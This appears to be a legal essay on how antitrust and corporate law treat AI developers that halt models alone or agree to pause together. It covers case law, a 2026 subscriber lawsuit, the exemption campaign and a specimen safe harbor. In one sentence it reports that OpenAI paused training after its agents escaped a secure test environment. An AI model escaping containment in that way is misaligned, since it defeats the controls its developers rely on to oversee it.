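Competitors can lawfully do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers pointed out that regional companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that this parallel conduct was not enough without facts suggesting an agreement. If researchers publish a method for getting biological weapons instructions out of every leading model, and three developers withdraw their models that week, the publication explains why they all withdrew at once.

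Companies can form an agreement without a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors mostly complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan depended on the others taking part.

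Judges also look for conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. This test is a problem for AI developers because a halt costs them much more when rivals keep selling. If a company refuses for months to withdraw its model, talks to two competitors, and then withdraws it on the same day as they do, a plaintiff will argue that only a promise from the others could explain the change. Minutes that record the company's own test results and its own estimate of the cost would help rebut this argument.

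The Federal Trade Commission can use its own statute to challenge a company for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival does not accept, but customers cannot sue over the invitation. In 2006 the commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war.

### Why safety is a poor defence for an agreement

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competition on price would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider that defence. It held that a court applying the Sherman Act may ask whether an agreement harms competition, but not whether competition is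 bad in that industry. The court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument. They might lose even if they showed that the danger is real, since under the decision, people who think competition is too dangerous should take that argument to Congress. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption partly for this reason.

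An agreement can be illegal even if it never mentions price. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers who agreed to hold back a riskier technology would be more sympathetic than these carmakers, who held back a safer one. But under *Professional Engineers*, that difference is unlikely to matter much in an American court.

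Competitors may still cooperate on much safety work. They can warn one another about a newly discovered attack or help design a common test for whether a model is dangerous, as long as each decides for itself how to respond. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that industry safety standards can benefit competition when experts set them on their merits, but it upheld a verdict against a steel conduit maker that had packed a standards meeting to block approval of plastic conduit. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room to work together than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests.

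Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, a joint request for government action generally does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the action would reduce competition.

An unlawful agreement can cost a company far more than the halt itself. A company convicted of a Sherman Act crime can be fined up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. A convicted executive can face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss and may collect the full amount from any one conspirator. The business judgment rule would not protect directors who knew the agreement was illegal.

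### The subscribers' suit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers to those services across the country.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint centres on the events of 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier.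 The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which *Noerr-Pennington* would probably protect.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) carried the same report the day after the filing, and the companies had not responded to a request for comment by then. The court does not appear to have issued any ruling in the case by early December.

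Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, and these companies would have a good argument for dismissal under *Twombly*. Publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from promising to slow down. The reported statements included no date, no limit on training and no penalty for a company that carried on. Amodei also wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some of the conversations he proposed, which suggests he did not think the companies had already struck a deal.

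The plaintiffs' best evidence may be Altman's reply, in which he wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs could read that as a commitment to act immediately with the other companies. OpenAI would presumably say that it meant its own safety work. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the companies may have to hand over their private messages from the weeks around 12 September, which would probably show what OpenAI meant.

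The subscribers would also have to prove a loss. Antitrust law treats lower quality as a harm to customers, just like a higher price, but here the subscribers would have to put a dollar value on improvements they never received. If they persuaded a jury that ten million subscribers had each received $2 a month less in value for a year, the loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million after trebling. OpenAI's consumer terms have required individual arbitration, so some subscribers might never reach a jury.

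The companies' conduct after 12 September could also become evidence. Fortune reported two weeks later that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November. The plaintiffs could argue that both decisions carried out the agreement. OpenAI can point to the escape, which would have been a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay, so it would have to rely on its security and alignment plans, and on any records showing that it decided alone.

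## Proposed legal protection for good-faith halts

In 2026 the largest AI companies asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law so they could agree to slow down together. Legal protection for a company that halts alone, against claims by its stockholders and customers, has attracted much less interest.

### Protection from stockholders

Directors who halt a model can already rely on the business judgment rule and usually on an exculpation clause. Directors of a public benefit corporation also have the safe harbor for balancing decisions. As of early December 2026, no bill or detailed scholarly proposal appears to offer directors extra protection for halting an AI system in good faith.

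One probable reason is that existing law leaves only small gaps. Delaware's exculpation clauses do not protect a chief executive from derivative claims over a halt, but the legislature could close that gap with an amendment to section 102(b)(7) that does not mention AI. An ordinary corporation's board also takes a risk if it records that a halt will bring stockholders nothing. The company can remove most of that risk by becoming a PBC beforehand. Since 2020, that change has generally required the votes of only a majority of the stock.

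### Protection from customers, suppliers and injured people

A developer that wants protection from claims by its customers and suppliers mostly has to negotiate contract clauses that permit a safety suspension. Statutes protect it mainly when it is following a government order. Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, for example, no one is liable for damages or penalties for an act that results from complying with an order under that statute.

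In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a federal AI law that contains no liability shield. He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace frontier development. He writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

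The outline could still reduce a company's legal exposure for some halts by having the government order them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a frontier model if the risk to the public is unacceptable, according to the extracts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A customer whose contract has a force majeure clause would find it hard to bring a claim over a launch that a regulator had blocked.

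Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. If Congress required this, stockholders could not blame the directors for the delay, and competitors would all wait without having to agree among themselves. The rule would not help a board that chose to withdraw a model already on sale.

Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, that would have overridden much state law. Overriding state AI rules might spare a developer some fines, such as those for reporting an incident late, but that is different from protecting directors against claims by their stockholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that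 the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under that test, few halts would have counted as ordered by the government.

California's SB 813 came closer to a true liability shield. An early version from 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The defence would have protected a company that sold a certified model, but it would not have covered the decision to withdraw one. It might even have weakened the case for a halt by reducing the liability risk of continued sales.

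### The campaign for an antitrust exemption

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against agreeing to such a pause. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn some agreements without hearing any justification. These include most agreements to limit output, and a joint pause takes that form.

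Felstead applies this to a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
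- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the plan is more defensible than a direct agreement. One company's failed test would still hold back another company's product, however.
- If the developers sign an agreement with one another, a court might condemn it outright. The terms that would make the agreement work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also prove that it existed.

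In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

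The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Justice Department had already taken a similar position. Gail Slater, a former head of its antitrust division, saw no case for exempting AI companies from antitrust law on national security grounds (MLex, *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*). In April 2026 the division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the rules on collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

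Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive. A company might sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still want permission to cooperate until Congress passes one. But Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Companies that supported such a law without asking for an exemption would be easier to believe.

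The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, although the White House may resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But lawmakers who want to regulate AI companies may not want to let them make agreements with one another, so an exemption may fare no better under the new majority.

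Few antitrust experts seem to want an exemption either. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of them whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the unnamed respondents opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One said industries had long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another warned that Congress might write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend or withdraw guidance.

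The companies have a better case for guidance than for an exemption. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers block cooperation for fear of antitrust law. This account comes from the industry, which would benefit from looser rules, but cautious lawyers probably do give such advice when no official guidance exists.

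In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued in a submission that collaboration between AI companies can strengthen competition. Felstead suggests that the agencies should explain in the new guidelines when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause.

### Asking permission under existing law

Miller notes that developers that want to cooperate already have several options, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The simplest is to describe the plan in writing to the Justice Department, which may then issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions.

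The process can be quick. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer health-related requests within seven days, and the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical suppliers to distribute protective equipment within about a week. But a letter covers only the conduct that the companies described, and the department can later change its position. A letter also does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit that Huamani reported in September.

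A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives much stronger protection. The government invites companies to make an agreement that helps national defence, a term the statute defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the companies' meetings, and the companies keep records. Companies that follow the rules have a defence to antitrust claims, including those by private plaintiffs.

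Section 708 also gives members a defence to claims for breach of contract if carrying out the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. It is therefore one of the few American laws that could protect companies in a joint pause from claims by both their competitors' customers and their own. Section 708 has no expiry date, unlike the president's power to demand priority for defence orders.

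The procedure is slow, however. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in 2020, the agreement took effect in August, five months after the president declared an emergency. The government must also be willing to sponsor the agreement, and an administration that sees a slowdown as an attempt by leading companies to keep out competitors is unlikely to do so.

### Models from other fields

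A proposal in Lawfare would add safe harbors for AI safety work to existing statutes, or copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Either change would help developers warn one another about dangers, but neither suits a joint pause. The cybersecurity exemption, which dates from 2015, does not let companies discuss "future competitive planning", so two developers could tell each other about a newly discovered attack but not when they would withdraw their models.

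Congress could extend an existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984. The Act covers joint research, joint production and, since 2004, bodies that set technical standards, but it does not currently cover an agreement to stop selling a product. Participants that notify the government of their venture generally owe only the actual loss if they lose a private antitrust suit, instead of three times the loss. If the extended Act covered a slowdown that a jury found had cost subscribers $240 million, the companies would owe $240 million rather than $720 million, plus legal costs.

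#### The year 2000 law

In the late 1990s, companies feared that old computers would fail in January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Many had information about which products would fail, but their lawyers worried that sharing it would invite lawsuits. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998.

If a company labeled a written statement about its own products a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", opponents in a civil suit generally could not use the statement to prove that its contents were true. Anyone who sued over a false statement needed unusually strong proof that the speaker had known it was false or had been reckless. The statute also exempted cooperation on the Year 2000 problem from antitrust law until July 2001, but not agreements to fix prices or output, divide markets or boycott anyone.

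A similar label could let an AI company explain why it had halted a model without giving plaintiffs an admission to use at trial. The exception for limiting output is a problem for anyone who wants to model protection for a joint pause on this law, because a pause limits output. There is also little evidence of how well the law worked. Few serious failures occurred in January 2000, but companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and nobody can tell how much the law contributed.

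#### Fast Track recalls

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, gives companies a reason to act quickly on their own. When a company reports a possible defect, the commission's staff normally investigate and may make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. Under the Fast Track programme, which began in 1995, they skip that finding if the company stops selling the product and starts a recall within 20 working days.

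The company avoids an official document that injured customers could cite against it. It gets no immunity from their lawsuits, and the commission can still fine it for reporting the defect too late.

The commission's performance reports have generally shown that more than 90% of Fast Track cases meet the 20-day deadline. Companies that expect to act quickly are the ones that apply, so the figure is weaker evidence of the programme's effect than it seems. Still, the programme has lasted three decades and remains popular with companies despite its modest benefit to them. An AI law might likewise encourage prompt halts without giving developers much immunity.

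### A specimen safe harbor

A legislature could combine features of these laws to protect a company that halts a model alone. The terms might look like this:

| Question | Specimen term |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | A majority of the directors who have no conflict of interest. An officer named in advance may stop the model first, but loses protection after seven days unless the board confirms the decision |
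| On what evidence? | A written report of a credible risk of death, serious injury or at least $100 million of damage, and a written estimate of what the halt will cost. Within 30 days, an independent evaluator must confirm that a careful developer could have thought the risk serious |
| For how long? | 90 days, renewable once after a new vote on new evidence |
| With what notice? | The regulator hears within 24 hours. Customers and the public learn the true reason when the model goes offline, but the company may hold back details that would help criminals |
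| On what other conditions? | The company refunds unused service, also stops its own products that use the model, and makes no agreement with competitors |
| Which claims does it bar? | Stockholders' claims against directors and officers for the lost revenue, and customers' claims for anything beyond a refund. Injured people may not use the halt to prove that the model was defective |

The safe harbor would not affect other claims, including those for securities fraud, insider trading, antitrust violations and injuries, and the company would still have to pay its suppliers. If directors failed to meet a condition of the safe harbor, the ordinary rules would apply, and a court could not treat that failure as evidence of a breach of duty. Otherwise, the law could leave some directors worse off than they would be without it.

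The evaluator's role is realistic, because Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. The statute would need to require developers to appoint the evaluator before any danger appears, so that they cannot choose a friendly one afterward.

Delaware could enact the part about stockholders for its own corporations. It could not easily rewrite customer contracts governed by California or New York law, so Congress would have to pass the rest. The federal law should probably apply only to contracts signed after it takes effect, since existing customers may have paid extra for a stronger promise of supply.

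### The invented company under the specimen

Suppose the safety team tells the invented company's chief executive that criminals are using the model to break into hospital networks. The chief executive withdraws the model that night. On the fourth day, the board reads the safety report and the finance team's $540 million estimate, and votes to keep the model offline for 90 days. The evaluator confirms the danger on day 20. The company has no contractual right to suspend service, and without the proposed protection its customers would win $60 million on top of their refunds.

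| Claim | Amount at stake | Under the safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders against the chief executive, for the first three days | $18 million | Barred |
| Stockholders against the directors, for the rest of the halt | $522 million | Barred, though an exculpation clause already blocks damages for carelessness |
| Customers, for losses beyond refunds | $60 million | Barred |
| Customers, for refunds | Up to $180 million | Still owed |
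| Computing suppliers | $300 million | Still owed |
| Investors, if the company lied in January about its hacking tests | $1.2 billion | Still owed |
| Patients harmed before the halt | Their full loss | Still owed |

The company saves only $60 million, which would rarely change a board's decision. The protection matters more to the chief executive, because nobody can revive the $18 million claim after a takeover or bankruptcy.

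The safe harbor also would not reduce the company's $160 million cash shortage. If the statute let the company postpone its $300 million computing bill, the company would finish the halt with $140 million to spare. That would help a cautious board far more than immunity from stockholder suits, but suppliers would have to cover the delayed payment.

If the evaluator concludes on day 20 that no careful developer would have worried, the company owes its customers the $60 million after all, but its directors can still rely on the business judgment rule.

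### Objections to a safe harbor

Directors arguably have enough protection already. Anthropic halted two models in 2026 without a special statute, and the reports of lawyers blocking action involve concerns about cooperation with rivals, not fear of stockholders. A new law is therefore unnecessary if its only aim is to reassure boards. The case for protecting officers is stronger because they may have to act within hours, but amending Delaware's exculpation statute would solve most of that problem with less effort than passing a new AI law.

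A company might also use the safe harbor to hide a commercial failure. If the model was losing customers, the board could cite a safety report, cancel unprofitable contracts and avoid paying damages. The evaluator could check whether the danger was real, but not why the board had acted on it. Where the danger is real, the public benefits from the halt whatever the motive, and the customers at least get refunds. Investors could still sue if the company had lied about falling sales. To stop a company from using a halt to escape only its worst contracts, the statute could require it to offer the same customers their old terms when the model returns.

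A dominant developer could likewise try to cut off a start-up that competes with its own coding assistant. The specimen makes this expensive by requiring the developer to withdraw its assistant too, and it leaves the start-up's antitrust claim intact.

Critics of the exemption campaign argue that legal protection would mainly help the companies that are already ahead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has an obvious interest in an agreement that freezes everyone's position.

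A serious objection to a joint pause is that it can protect large developers from smaller competitors. If a developer with 40% of the market and a newcomer with 2% both stop improving their models for six months, the newcomer loses its best chance to catch up. A company that halts alone helps the newcomer, because its customers can switch to the newcomer the same day. The proposed protection therefore excludes any halt that competitors agree on.

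The proposed protection could still favour large companies, though less obviously. A developer worth $100 billion can easily keep an independent evaluator under contract, while a start-up with 20 employees may not be able to afford one. A public body that evaluated small developers' models for free would remove much of that disadvantage, provided it could do the work within 30 days.
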